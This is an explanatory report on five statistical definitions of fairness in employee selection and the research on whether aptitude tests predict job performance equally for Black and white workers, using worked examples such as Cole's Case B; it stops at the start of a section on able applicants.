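# Five definitions of fair employee selection and their long-run effects on the hiring of Black applicants and on productivity

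## Why fair hiring needs a statistical definition

Fair employee selection is the problem of how an employer should choose among job applicants from different racial or ethnic groups when those groups differ in their average scores on the hiring test. Since the 1960s, personnel psychologists have proposed statistical definitions of fairness, which are rules about how test scores, job performance and hiring decisions should relate in each group. The rules select the same people if scores and performance follow the same pattern in every group. Otherwise they conflict, and the employer's choice of rule affects how many Black applicants are hired and how productive the workforce is. In *The long-range impact of five definitions of "fair" employee selection*, Steffy and Ledvinka (1989) asked how five such definitions would affect Black employment and employee productivity over the long run.

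### Forecasting performance from a score

An employer with more applicants than jobs has to reject some of them before seeing any of them work. It relies on a predictor, a measure available at the time of hiring, usually a test score. The predictor should forecast the criterion, a measure of later job performance. The glossary of the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *The Validity of Testing in Education and Employment* (1993) lists productivity, accident rates, absenteeism and supervisors' ratings among the possible criteria. The choice matters because most definitions of fairness assume that the criterion itself is fair. If supervisors rate Black workers unfairly low, a test that forecasts those ratings well will carry the unfairness into hiring.

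The standard deviation expresses how much people vary on both measures. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. When scores follow the bell-shaped normal curve, about two thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the mean, and about 16 percent lie more than one standard deviation above it. Expressing scores in standard deviations makes it possible to compare results on a 100-point test with ratings on a five-point scale.

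Validity here means the correlation between predictor and criterion, which ranges from −1 to +1, with 0 for no relation. (Testing specialists also use the word more broadly, for how well the evidence supports any conclusion drawn from a score.) Real validities are modest. The US Employment Service used the General Aptitude Test Battery to refer job seekers to employers. The National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting* estimates the test's average validity at .30 after statistical corrections, with about 90 percent of the jobs between .20 and .40.

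The regression line is the straight line that best predicts the criterion from the predictor. With both measures in standard deviations from their means, its equation is

Ŷ = rX

where X is the test score, Ŷ the predicted performance and r the validity. At a validity of .5, someone who scores one standard deviation above the mean should perform half a standard deviation above the mean on the job. Actual performance scatters around that prediction with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). This comes to .87 at a validity of .5 and to .95 at a validity of .3, against 1 with no test at all. So a test of ordinary validity leaves most of the uncertainty about any one applicant in place, and an employer gains from it mainly on the average of many hires.

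To use the line for hiring decisions, the employer needs a cutoff, the lowest score at which it will hire. Aguinis and Smith (2007), in *Understanding the Impact of Test Validity and Bias on Selection Errors*, choose the performance an employer wants and use the line to find the score that predicts it. An employer with a fixed number of openings can instead hire from the top of the list until the jobs are filled. Either way, the cutoff determines each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the employer hires. With a single cutoff, a group with lower average scores will usually have a lower selection rate. A marked shortfall is called adverse impact, and under the 1978 US guidelines the usual threshold is a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's.

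### Four outcomes of a hiring decision

Suppose that performance above some pass mark counts as success. An applicant above the cutoff is hired and either succeeds (rightly hired) or fails (wrongly hired, a false positive). An applicant below the cutoff is rejected and would have either failed (rightly rejected) or succeeded (wrongly rejected, a false negative). Employers soon find out which applicants they wrongly hired, but they almost never learn which ones they wrongly rejected.

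Researchers can count all four outcomes by testing people who already hold the job. The National Academies committee did this with a study of 91 white and 45 Black carpenters who had taken the aptitude test and whose supervisors had rated their work. It split each group into high and low scorers and into good and poor workers, at cutoffs it described as arbitrary.

| Outcome if the test had decided | White carpenters | Black carpenters |
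|---|---|---|
| Passed the test, good worker (rightly hired) | 60 | 8 |
| Passed the test, poor worker (wrongly hired) | 9 | 5 |
| Failed the test, poor worker (rightly rejected) | 11 | 24 |
| Failed the test, good worker (wrongly rejected) | 11 | 8 |

Whether the test treats Black carpenters fairly depends on whether we compare the carpenters who passed or the carpenters who were good workers. Among those who passed, 38 percent of the Black carpenters and 13 percent of the white carpenters were poor workers, so a passing score overstated how well Black carpenters would do. By this measure, the test is unfair to white carpenters. But among the good workers, half of the Black carpenters failed the test, compared with 15 percent of the white carpenters, which makes it unfair to Black carpenters. Both calculations are correct and use the same 136 people. However, only 13 Black carpenters passed,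 and both calculations depend on the supervisors having rated fairly, so the figures are more useful as an illustration of the arithmetic than as evidence about carpenters.

A larger sample would not remove the conflict. When one group averages lower on both the test and the job, a common cutoff will usually screen out a larger share of its good workers and let through a larger share of the other group's poor ones. This happens even if the test predicts performance equally well for everyone. The committee stressed that the cause is the scores and not race as such, since low scorers of any race are more likely to be wrongly rejected. It concluded that a test can satisfy both ideas of fairness only if it predicts perfectly or if every group has the same joint distribution of scores and performance. Its own test met neither condition. Choosing a definition of fairness therefore means deciding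 which comparison counts.

### The debate from 1966 to 1976

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 made that decision urgent. Title VII outlawed employment discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin, but it left testing legal. As the National Academies' *Issues in Equity and Law* recounts, Senators Clifford Case and Joseph Clark won an amendment that allowed professionally developed ability tests. They stated for the record that employers need not abandon a genuine test of qualifications just because some groups did better on it through differences in background and education. In 1966 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which Congress had created to promote compliance, interpreted discrimination to include practices with an adverse impact as well as intentional bias. The Supreme Court agreed in 1971, so employers who used tests might be held liable for the results even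 if they had not intended to discriminate.

Psychologists tried to define when a test with unequal results was fair. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, a history for machine-learning researchers, date the main effort to 1966–1976. In 1966 Robert Guion wrote that an employer discriminates unfairly when people with equal chances of succeeding at a job have unequal chances of getting it. The same year, T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service supplied a definition that researchers could check against data. In *Test Bias* (Cleary, 1966), she called a test biased for members of a group if its predictions for them are consistently too high or too low.

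Many people at the time expected tests to fail Black applicants in this way. In 1968 the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights passed on a warning from a New York University study that a test valid for one ethnic group might not predict performance in another. Cleary had compared Scholastic Aptitude Test scores with grades at three integrated colleges. At two of them she found no significant difference between the regression lines of Black and white students. The lines did differ significantly at the third, but there the test predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned.

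Criticism of the tests continued after her result. In 1969 the newly formed Association of Black Psychologists called for a moratorium on standardized tests, which it accused of justifying the denial of economic opportunity. Objections within the profession were more technical. In 1971 Robert Thorndike argued that attention should move from the test to how employers use it, and that fair use could require different cutoffs for different groups. He also complained that the discussion had treated the criterion as perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased. The same year, Einhorn and Bass turned Guion's idea into a working procedure, and Richard Darlington wrote several definitions in a common notation. Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions conflict except when the test predicts perfectly or when performance has no correlation with group membership. Nancy Cole's *Bias in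 Selection* then compared the existing rules and proposed another, based on applicants who would succeed if hired.

Five definitions from this literature have carried most of the argument:

- Equal prediction, which is Cleary's, requires a score to forecast the same performance whatever the applicant's group.
- Under equal risk, the rule of Guion and of Einhorn and Bass, every person hired must clear the same minimum probability of success.
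- Thorndike's constant ratio has the employer hire from each group in proportion to the share of that group able to succeed.
- Conditional probability, which Cole called equal opportunity, gives applicants able to succeed the same chance of a job in every group.
- Equal selection rates, one form of quota, means hiring the same share of each group's applicants.

Authors have used the same names for different fairness rules. Lewis (1979), in *A Comparison of Three Models for Determining Test Fairness*, credits Einhorn and Bass with a rule under which the same proportion of the people hired from each group succeeds. Their own rule requires applicants right at the cutoff to have the same chance of success in each group. The average success of applicants above the cutoff can still differ between groups.

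The debate peaked in March 1976, when the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted an issue to it. In the lead article, Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick argued that rules of group parity could permit the discrimination they were supposed to correct. They wanted selectors to put explicit values on the possible outcomes and maximize expected utility. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, work on quantitative definitions seems to have stopped after that. The competing definitions expressed different values, and statistics could not settle which values to choose. Looking back in 2001, Cole herself judged that the research had produced no agreed method for telling whether a test is fair.

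Lewis, who worked for the Federal Aviation Administration, reached a similar conclusion by simulation. She generated 100 samples of 1,000 people, drew a "minority" of 100 at random from each, applied three rules and found no compelling statistical reason to prefer any of them. She was very unlikely to find one with this design, because both groups came from the same population and the rules conflict when the populations differ.

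### A common pool of applicants

A conflict of this kind is easiest to follow when every rule is applied to the same applicants. Cole worked through five hypothetical applicant pools, and this report uses her Case B, taken from Thorndike, to illustrate all five definitions. The two groups in Case B have the same regression line, but the minority group averages lower on both the test and performance. Cole called this pattern common in studies of college admissions. Scores and performance are normally distributed in each group, and the table gives both in standard deviations, with the majority's average set at zero.

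| Case B | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants, for 100 jobs in all | 100 | 400 |
| Average test score | −1 | 0 |
| Average performance | −0.5 | 0 |
| Validity | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Applicants able to succeed | about 31 | 200 |

These parameters are consistent with each other, since on a shared line with a slope of 0.5, a gap of one standard deviation in test scores implies a gap of half a standard deviation in performance. Cole sets the threshold for success at the majority's average performance. Half of the majority would therefore succeed if hired, as would 30.85 percent of the minority, the share of a normal curve more than half a standard deviation above its mean. That makes about 231 able applicants for 100 jobs, so an employer must turn away more than half of them under any rule.

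An applicant who scores at the majority average has an even chance of succeeding. One standard deviation higher the chance is about 72 percent, and one standard deviation lower it is about 28 percent. These chances are the same in both groups, so the test has no predictive bias at all. The calculation can also run the other way, from performance Y back to the score one would expect of a person who performs at that level:

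majority: 0.5Y

minority: −1 + 0.5(Y + 0.5) = 0.5Y − 0.75

Among people who would do the job equally well, minority applicants therefore score three quarters of a standard deviation lower on average. The carpenters' puzzle also appears in Case B, without the complications of small samples and doubtful ratings.

It is also hypothetical, and taking its minority group to stand for Black applicants is an assumption. Its validity of 0.5 is high compared with the 0.30 that the National Academies committee estimated for a widely used test. Using a single regression line for both groups is a simplification, because the committee found somewhat lower validity for Black workers than for white workers and a slight tendency for a common line to overpredict Black workers' performance.

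In a paper for the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, Cole wrote that a difference between groups' average scores cannot by itself show whether a test is biased. A test measures what people can do when they take it, so groups that have had unequal opportunities to learn will score differently. She rejected as unsupported the further inference that Black and white students with the same previous education would have different prospects in college.

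Nobody can infer a particular applicant's ability from a group average either. In Case B, about 16 of the 100 minority applicants score above the majority average, and 200 of the 400 majority applicants score below it.

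## Fairness as equal treatment of equal predicted performance

One natural standard of fairness is to hire whoever is likely to do the job best. Applicants with the same prospects then get the same treatment, whatever group they belong to. Two of the five definitions are based on this standard. Equal prediction compares applicants by their expected performance, and equal risk compares them by their chance of reaching a pass mark.

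### The case for hiring by forecast

The ideal is older than employment testing. Nieli (2019), in *Merit vs. Equality*, describes "the career open to the talents", a phrase that Napoleon popularized in the early nineteenth century. It meant filling France's civil service and army with the people most qualified for the work, in a society where birth had often decided who got these positions. Much of the ideal's appeal survives. An applicant rejected in favor of someone with lower predicted performance has a complaint that is hard to answer, and it is no easier to answer when the two belong to different races. Patients are also worse off when a hospital hires a nurse whom it expects to do the work less well.

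Hiring by forecast also produces the best average performance that the available information allows. If an employer has hired one applicant and rejected another with a higher forecast, swapping the two raises the workforce's expected performance. The employer can keep swapping until no rejected applicant has a higher forecast than anyone it hired. A fixed ranking also leaves less room for prejudice. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, defenders of testing worried that interviews and other substitutes would let in more subjective bias.

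Susan Sturm and Lani Guinier, who criticize selection by test, describe merit in much the same way, as having the qualities needed to perform well in a job. They object to equating merit with rank on a paper-and-pencil test, but the case for hiring by forecast depends on doing so. Ranking applicants by score ranks them by expected performance only if a given score forecasts the same performance in every group, which is the condition Cleary defined.

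### Equal prediction

Under Cleary's 1968 definition, a test is biased if it makes "consistent nonzero errors of prediction" for members of a group. Every test makes errors about individuals, so only the group's average error counts. Cleary thought the word "unfair" applied especially when the predictions were too low, but a test that consistently predicts too high for a group is also biased under her definition.

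If the groups have different lines, an employer can still treat equal forecasts equally by using each group's own line. This is how Cole applies the definition. With intercept a and slope b, an applicant's forecast is a + bX. Each group's cutoff is the score that produces the lowest forecast the employer will accept:

a₁ + b₁X₁ = a₂ + b₂X₂

In Cole's Case A, the two groups perform equally well on average, but the minority group averages one standard deviation lower on the test. The lines are parallel:

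minority: Ŷ = 0.5 + 0.5X

majority: Ŷ = 0.5X

To fill 100 jobs from 100 minority and 400 majority applicants, the employer has to accept applicants whose predicted performance is above 0.42. Minority applicants reach that level with a score of −0.16, while majority applicants need 0.84. A single cutoff score would hold the minority group to a higher standard of expected performance. Many critics of testing feared this pattern, but Cole judged it very rare in the studies then available, most of them about college admissions.

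If the minority group's regression line lies below the majority's, using a separate line for each group gives the minority group a higher cutoff. For parallel lines, the distance between the cutoffs is the gap between the intercepts divided by the slope, so even a small gap can put the cutoffs far apart when the test predicts weakly. A gap of 0.1 puts them 0.2 standard deviations apart at a slope of 0.5, and 0.5 standard deviations apart at a slope of 0.2.

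Darlington's algebra, which Hutchinson and Mitchell restate, shows that when two groups share a regression line, as in Case B, the gap in their scores equals the gap in their performance divided by the test's validity. The less valid the test, the larger the score gap that counts as unbiased. If two groups differ by 0.3 standard deviations in performance, a test with a validity of .9 meets Cleary's definition when their scores differ by a third of a standard deviation. A test with a validity of .3 meets it when their scores differ by a full standard deviation, more than three times the performance gap.

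### Equal risk

Guion's definition of 1966 concerned people with equal probabilities of success. He recognized that an employer can observe success and failure but never a probability, so someone has to estimate it from a model. Einhorn and Bass did so by using the scatter around the regression line as well as the line itself. If performance scatters normally around the forecast with standard deviation σ, and success means reaching a pass mark Yₚ, then

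P(success | X) = Φ((Ŷ − Yₚ) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal curve that lies below z. An employer that insists on a 70 percent chance of success needs a forecast about half of σ above the pass mark. It can fix the level of risk in advance. Alternatively, as in Cole's version, it can adjust the level until the jobs are full, provided that applicants at the cutoff have the same chance in every group.

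Equal risk and equal prediction select the same people when both groups have the same regression line and the same scatter around it. In Case B, both give a cutoff of 0.71, where the chance of success is 66 percent. The two definitions can select different people when the scatter differs. Suppose both groups have the line Ŷ = 0.5X and a pass mark of 0, but the standard deviation of performance around the line is 0.87 in the majority group and 1.2 in the minority group. Equal prediction still gives both groups the same cutoff. Equal risk, with a required 70 percent chance of success, sets the cutoff at 0.91 for the majority and 1.26 for the minority, because a minority applicant with the same forecast is more likely to fall short of the pass mark.

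Cole's conclusion that poor prediction lowers a group's chances under equal risk holds only when the employer demands better than even odds of success. If the employer will accept a 30 percent chance, the cutoffs become −0.91 and −1.26, with the lower cutoff for the group whose performance is harder to predict. A wider scatter of actual performance around predicted performance makes strong candidates riskier, but it also gives weak candidates a better chance of succeeding.

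Which rule is better depends on how the employer values performance. In sales, each additional unit may be worth about as much as the last, so average performance matters and equal prediction fits. Equal risk fits better for a job with a safety standard that a worker either meets or fails, but it treats a worker who barely passes the same as an outstanding one.

### Whether race may enter the forecast

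An employer that uses separate regression lines must consider each applicant's race, and people who agree on hiring by predicted performance disagree about whether it should. In 1976 John Hunter and Frank Schmidt, whom Hutchinson and Mitchell credit with bringing ethical theory into the debate, distinguished three positions: unqualified individualism, qualified individualism and quotas.

Unqualified individualists want the most accurate forecast for each applicant and will use any information that improves it, including race. They believe that ignoring a real difference between the groups' regression lines means treating some people as better or worse prospects than they are. They support equal prediction with a separate line for each group, and equal risk with separate lines and separate estimates of the scatter around them.

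Qualified individualists also want to hire on merit, but they refuse to use race as a predictor even where it would make forecasts more accurate. They support one equation and one cutoff for everyone. This satisfies Cleary's definition when the groups' regression lines are the same. If the lines differ, a qualified individualist has to tolerate consistent errors in predicting one group's performance or look for better predictors, so that adding race would no longer improve the forecasts.

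Supporters of quotas hold that each group is entitled to a share of the jobs, which leads to equal selection rates or some other fixed proportion. The constant ratio and conditional probability definitions are closer to this position than to individualism, since both adjust cutoffs to bring groups into a set relation. Unlike a pure quota, however, they tie that relation to ability.

The choice between the two kinds of individualism would hardly matter if every group had the same regression line. But if a common line overpredicts the performance of Black workers, an unqualified individualist would have to require higher scores from Black applicants than from white ones.

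### Same line, same validity, same success rate

Three claims about a hiring test are easy to confuse: that it has the same regression line in each group, that it has the same validity in each group, and that the people hired from each group succeed equally often. Any of these can be true while another is false.

The slope of a regression line and the validity are related by

r = b × (standard deviation of X) / (standard deviation of Y)

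Suppose two groups have the same line, Ŷ = 0.5X, and the same scatter of 0.87 around it, but scores have a standard deviation of 1 in the first group and 0.5 in the second. A given score predicts the same performance in both groups, with the same precision. The validity is .50 in the first group and .28 in the second only because the second group's scores vary less. In Case A, by contrast, the validity is .5 in both groups, but the lines are half a standard deviation of performance apart. For these reasons, the National Academies' *Differential Validity and Differential Prediction* treats a comparison of lines as more informative about bias than a comparison of validities.

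To illustrate success rates among the people hired, suppose instead that an employer hires everyone with a middle or high score, resulting in 100 hires from each of three groups.

| Group | Chance of success, middle score | Chance of success, high score | Hired with middle score | Hired with high score | Success rate among those hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 80% | 40 | 60 | 68% |
| B | 50% | 80% | 80 | 20 | 56% |
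| C | 60% | 80% | 60 | 40 | 68% |

A given score predicts the same chance of success in groups A and B, yet the people hired from B succeed less often because a larger share of them scored near the cutoff. Groups A and C have the same success rate, even though middle scorers in C are more likely to succeed than middle scorers in A. An employer that compared only success rates would wrongly suspect bias between A and B and miss the bias between A and C.

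Machine-learning researchers use the term "predictive parity" for an equal success rate among those selected from each group. Robert Linn described it in 1973 without recommending it. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, he seems to have mistakenly credited it to Guion and to Einhorn and Bass. To equalize the success rates of groups A and B, the employer would have to be stricter with B, the group with lower scores. The adjustment would be small in Case B, because about 76 percent of the majority hires and 74 percent of the minority hires would succeed with the common cutoff of 0.71.

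Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts, in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* (2008), proved that the pattern is general. If a test measures ability in the same way in two groups with equal spread but different average ability, and both groups face one cutoff, the accepted members of the higher-scoring group will include a larger share of suitable people. A lower success rate among Black hires is poor evidence that an employer has favored Black applicants, because the same difference would appear with a sound test and one cutoff.

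### Whether tests predict alike for Black and white workers

Researchers usually check for equal prediction by fitting one equation to both groups:

Y = b₀ + b₁X + b₂G + b₃XG

Here G is 1 for members of one group and 0 for members of the other. If b₃ differs from zero, the groups' lines have different slopes. If only b₂ differs from zero, the lines are parallel but have different intercepts.

The National Academies committee compared the regression lines for Black and nonminority workers in 72 studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery, each with at least 50 workers from each group. The studies included 6,290 Black and 11,923 nonminority workers, and almost all of them measured performance by supervisors' ratings. The slopes differed significantly in only 2 of the 72 studies. The intercepts differed significantly in 26 of the other 70, and the nonminority line was higher in 25 of those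 26. The median gap between the intercepts across all 72 studies was about 0.24 standard deviations of performance.

In practice, employers would use one prediction line fitted to everyone. The committee compared that line's forecasts with those from a line fitted to Black workers alone. For Black workers with average scores for their group, the common line overpredicted performance by a median of 0.13 standard deviations. The overprediction was 0.05 for those one standard deviation below that average and 0.18 for those one standard deviation above it, and employers are most likely to hire high scorers.

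With these figures, Hunter and Schmidt's qualified and unqualified individualists would set very different cutoffs. The test's average validity in these studies was .19 for nonminority workers and lower for Black workers. Dividing an intercept gap of 0.24 by a slope of that size gives more than one standard deviation. An unqualified individualist who took the numbers at face value would set the cutoff for Black applicants that much higher than the cutoff for white applicants, on a test where Black applicants already average about one standard deviation lower. A qualified individualist would keep the common cutoff and accept the error.

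*The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) reviewed 85 years of research and reported that studies had usually found no predictive bias against minorities or women. Researchers in the Netherlands, Israel and South Africa reached similar conclusions about ethnic groups in those countries. The textbook view was that slopes hardly ever differ and that differences in intercepts favor the minority group.

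In 2010, Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce challenged both parts of this view in *Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing*. They simulated nearly 16 billion samples, covering more than three million combinations of sample size, true bias, reliability and other conditions. They argued that most studies are too small to detect a difference in slopes. The median validation study in *Personnel Psychology* between 1954 and 1969 had 68 people, and a later review of three journals found a median of 113.

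Even very large samples can be too small to detect a difference in slopes. In 1999, Maria Rotundo and Paul Sackett compared 17,020 white workers with 1,212 Black workers and found no such difference. The observed validities were .15 and .10. Aguinis and colleagues calculated that the study had about a 10 percent chance of detecting a slope difference, using assumed values for the reliability of the ratings and for prior selection on the test. An 80 percent chance would have required about 90,000 white and 32,000 Black workers, along with much more reliable ratings. In a second comparison, with 6,296 Black workers, the chance was 5.1 percent. This low chance matters less because the validities were .15 and .14, and such a small difference would barely affect anyone's predicted performance.

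The criticism does apply to the 72 aptitude test studies. Only 2 had significantly different slopes, but the nonminority slope was steeper in 47 of the 72, and the average difference was greater than chance would explain. The slopes therefore probably differ somewhat, but individual studies fail to detect the difference.

The complaint about intercepts was the opposite one, that the standard method finds overprediction where none exists. Aguinis and Culpepper, in *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing* (published online in 2023), derive how this can happen. A test score is a person's true score plus random error. Suppose that true scores forecast performance identically in two groups, with a slope of 0.5, and that the groups' averages differ by one standard deviation. If random error makes up 20 percent of the variance in test scores, the observed slope shrinks to 0.4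 in both groups. The flatter lines no longer coincide, and the lower-scoring group's line falls below the other by

0.5 × (1 − 0.8) × 1 = 0.1

standard deviations of performance. A researcher would report overprediction of the lower-scoring group, although ability translates into performance in the same way for everyone.

The overprediction is real for an employer, who sees test scores with their error included. The employer's forecasts for the lower-scoring group would run a tenth of a standard deviation too high. But this does not show that the test overstates that group's ability. Borsboom and colleagues go further, concluding from work by Roger Millsap that, except in unusual cases, a test on which groups truly differ cannot both measure ability in the same way in each group and have the same regression line in each. One way to equalize the lines would be to add questions biased against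 the lower-scoring group. Borsboom and colleagues argue convincingly that equal measurement is the better definition of an unbiased test. But their argument does not settle whom an employer should hire, since the employer has only the scores.

Berry and Zhao (2015), in *Addressing Criticisms of Existing Predictive Bias Research*, replied to the 2010 paper without using the disputed intercept test. They worked from averages of earlier studies. In standard deviations, a common slope predicts a performance gap equal to the validity times the gap in test scores, and overprediction is the amount by which the actual performance gap exceeds this. Black and white workers differ by about one standard deviation on tests like the General Aptitude Test Battery. In performance, McKay and McDaniel, in *A Reexamination of Black–White Mean Differences in Work Performance* (2006), found an average gap of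 0.27. A rough calculation from these two figures gives

- overprediction of 0.08 if the validity is .19,
- underprediction of 0.03 if it is .30,
- underprediction of 0.23 if it is .50.

The direction of the bias can therefore depend on how researchers correct the validity for imperfect data. They cannot fairly correct the validity alone, because the workers in a study have already been selected, which also shrinks the gaps between groups in scores and performance. Berry and Zhao used corrected estimates for the key quantities and still found that tests typically overpredict Black workers' job performance. The overprediction held across levels of job complexity, and whether or not the slopes differed.

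Research on Hispanic workers shows how much such calculations can depend on data and method. In 2020 Christopher Berry and colleagues concluded that ability tests underpredict Hispanic job performance much of the time. *Challenging conclusions about predictive bias* (Sackett, Zhang and Berry, 2021), a reanalysis that Berry coauthored, used 119 studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery and found overprediction of 0.04 to 0.20 standard deviations. Much of the change came from using different studies and different corrections for prior selection.

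The most recent data in this dispute come from colleges. Aguinis and Culpepper analyzed the first-year grades of 29,734 Black and 304,372 white students in 247 entering classes. For each class they fitted one line for both groups, parallel lines, and lines free to differ in slope and intercept. They compared the three using the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalizes extra terms. The lines that differed in both slope and intercept fitted best in all 247 classes.

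Such a uniform result is surprising, because the average class had only about 120 Black students, and Aguinis and Culpepper had themselves argued that even much larger samples miss differences in slope. The criterion also doesn't show the direction or size of a bias. Jeffrey Dahlke and Paul Sackett measured the size in 2022 and concluded that predictive bias is small and consists of overprediction for underrepresented groups. A real difference can still be too small to change many decisions. College grades also depend on which courses students take, so neither result applies directly to jobs.

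On the evidence so far, a common regression line probably overpredicts Black workers' performance in jobs where supervisors rate it, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. In these jobs, the early fear that tests would underpredict their performance looks mistaken.

### Lower validity and the dispute over range restriction

The finding on validity is less reassuring than the finding on regression lines. Across the 72 studies, the National Academies committee found an average validity of .12 for Black workers and .19 for nonminority workers, before any corrections. In a quarter of the studies, the validity for Black workers was .03 or less. The committee thought this raised serious questions about using the test for Black applicants at all.

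Most psychologists had by then dismissed such differences as products of small samples. A meta-analysis by Berry and colleagues reopened the question in 2011. Roth, Le and colleagues, in *Differential Validity for Cognitive Ability Tests in Employment and Educational Settings*, summarize the results:

| Setting | Validity for white people | Validity for Black people |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian jobs | .19 | .16 |
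| Education | .34 | .30 |
| Military | .34 | .17 |

Berry's team had only observed correlations and could not correct them for range restriction. Researchers can compare scores with performance only for people who were selected. If an employer used the test to select them, the low scorers are missing, the remaining scores are closer together, and the correlation falls. Using the same cutoff for both groups removes more of the lower-scoring group and leaves its scores even closer together. In an example from Hunter and colleagues in 1979, the true validity is .50 in both groups, the groups' average scores differ by one standard deviation, and the employer hires 40 percent of white applicants. Among those hired, the observed validity is .31 for white workers and .23 for Black workers.

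Roth and colleagues measured range restriction among real applicants. A cutoff that passed 80 percent of more than 3,000 applicants for administrative assistant jobs reduced the standard deviation of white applicants' scores to 75 percent of its original value and that of Black applicants' scores to 64 percent. With a cutoff that passed 40 percent of over 100,000 applicants to a federal agency, the figures were 26 and 15 percent. The researchers then simulated selection from populations with equal validities and found that range restriction alone could produce differences in validity like those observed in civilian jobs and education, but not the one observed in the military.

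This shows that range restriction could explain the civilian difference, but not that it does. That depends largely on how employers originally chose the workers in each study. Sackett, Zhang and Berry reanalyzed General Aptitude Test Battery studies, about 83 percent of which tested people already on the job, and argued that there was little or no range restriction among these workers. In-Sue Oh, one of Roth's co-authors, disputed this in 2023. If there was little restriction, it can hardly account for the gap between .12 and .19.

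Selection on the test score itself lowers the correlation between scores and performance but does not change the regression line, provided that the line is straight. A lower validity among Black employees is therefore compatible with equal prediction among applicants, as in the earlier example where halving the spread of scores reduced the validity from .50 to .28. The slight difference in slopes across the 72 studies suggests that bunched scores do not fully explain the lower validity in those studies.

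### Whether supervisors' ratings are biased

All these comparisons assume that the criterion is an unbiased measure of job performance. If supervisors rated Black workers 0.13 standard deviations too low, that bias alone would produce the committee's median overprediction for Black workers with average scores. If the bias were larger, the test would underpredict Black workers' true performance.

There is some evidence that raters favor workers of their own race. In 1985, Kraiger and Ford combined 74 studies, 14 of which also had Black raters. White raters scored the average white worker above 64 percent of Black workers. Black raters scored the average Black worker above 67 percent of white workers. McKay and McDaniel report these gaps as 0.37 standard deviations in favor of white workers and 0.45 in favor of Black workers. If the raters in each group favored their own race equally, the true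 difference would be close to zero. That inference is shaky, because the raters were not all judging the same people, few studies had Black raters, and the analysis mixed laboratory experiments with real workplaces. The gap in white raters' scores was smaller in samples with a higher proportion of Black workers. Training the raters made no significant difference.

Another way to test ratings for bias is to compare them with objective records such as units produced, accidents or absences. If bias caused the gap in ratings, the gap should be smaller in the records. A 1986 meta-analysis by Ford and colleagues found almost the same average gap on objective measures (0.21) as on ratings (0.20). In 2002, Chung-Yan and Cronshaw found a gap of 0.12 on objective measures and 0.30 on ratings, which is what biased ratings would produce. In 2003, Philip Roth and colleagues found larger gaps on objective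 measures than on ratings for several kinds of performance. For quantity of work, the gap was 0.32 on objective measures and 0.09 on ratings, although these figures came from only three and five studies.

The kind of performance measured may explain some of the conflict. McKay and McDaniel, in what was then the largest meta-analysis, found bigger gaps on measures that depend heavily on cognitive ability, such as tests of job knowledge. Objective measures are often of this kind, so comparing them with ratings may mix the effect of bias with the effect of what is being measured. Supervisors may also mark Black workers down because they have a low opinion of them, or up because they fear a lawsuit.

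Waldman and Avolio (1991) found that Black workers in the aptitude test's validation studies received lower ratings than white workers, but that the difference largely disappeared after they adjusted for cognitive ability, education and experience. Prejudice therefore probably does not explain the whole gap. However, the analysis cannot rule out a bias as small as a tenth of a standard deviation, which would be enough to change the usual conclusion about overprediction. However researchers measure performance, the performance gap is much smaller than the gap in test scores, which is about one standard deviation.

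### When the test predicts poorly for one group

Cole objected that separate regression lines usually set a higher cutoff for a group whose performance the test predicts poorly. Intuitively, greater uncertainty seems a reason to give people the benefit of the doubt, but equal prediction does the opposite. This objection would hold even if the ratings were perfect.

Suppose that two groups have the same average performance and the same average test score, both zero. The slope relating performance to test score is 0.5 in the majority group and 0.2 in the minority group. An employer that requires predicted performance of at least 0.4 will hire majority applicants who score above 0.8 and minority applicants who score above 2. It hires 21 percent of the majority and 2 percent of the minority, although the groups contain equal numbers of good workers. Cole's Case C has the same structure. The minority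 applicants are at a disadvantage through no fault of their own, because someone else chose a test that predicts their performance poorly.

The reply is that the employer does not know which of the minority applicants are the good ones. If it hired everyone who scored above 0.8 in both groups, the majority hires would perform 0.68 standard deviations above average and the minority hires only 0.27. A score of 0.8 is weak evidence of ability for minority applicants, and treating it as strong evidence would mean passing over majority applicants with higher predicted performance. Poor prediction can also help a group. Forecasts from a weak test stay close to the group's average, which hurts the group when the employer's standard is above that average and helps it when the standard is below. An employer in this example that accepted anyone with a forecast above −0.4 would hire 79 percent of the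 majority and 98 percent of the minority.

Defenders of equal prediction would therefore improve the test rather than change the standard. Schmidt and Hunter estimated that a mental ability test combined with a work sample, in which applicants perform part of the job, reaches an average validity of .63. A better test predicts higher performance for able applicants in the poorly predicted group, so the employer can find them. Cole agreed that better predictors help everyone, but she thought the employer should bear the burden of poor prediction until it had them. Under equal prediction, an employer that can fill its jobs from the majority group has little reason to pay for a test that predicts well for the minority.

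This last point holds despite the reply, even with a common cutoff. Black applicants average about one standard deviation lower on the General Aptitude Test Battery, so a common cutoff rejects many more of them, including many who could do the job. The employer learns very little from the scores about which Black applicants will perform well. At a validity of .12, a Black applicant who scores one standard deviation above the Black average should perform only 0.12 standard deviations better than one who scores at that average. The National Academies committee warned that using the test on Black applicants without regard to race would bring very modest gains in performance and a substantial adverse impact, even though the test's predictions were not biased against them.

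## Fairness to applicants who could do the job

Some applicants with low test scores would do the job well, but an employer that ranks applicants by forecast job performance turns most of them away. Under Robert Thorndike's constant ratio and Nancy Cole's conditional probability, the fairness of a hiring rule depends on how these people fare. Both definitions compare those hired with the able applicants, meaning those who would reach the pass mark for success if hired. Both usually require a lower cutoff for a lower-scoring group.

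### The claim of the able applicant

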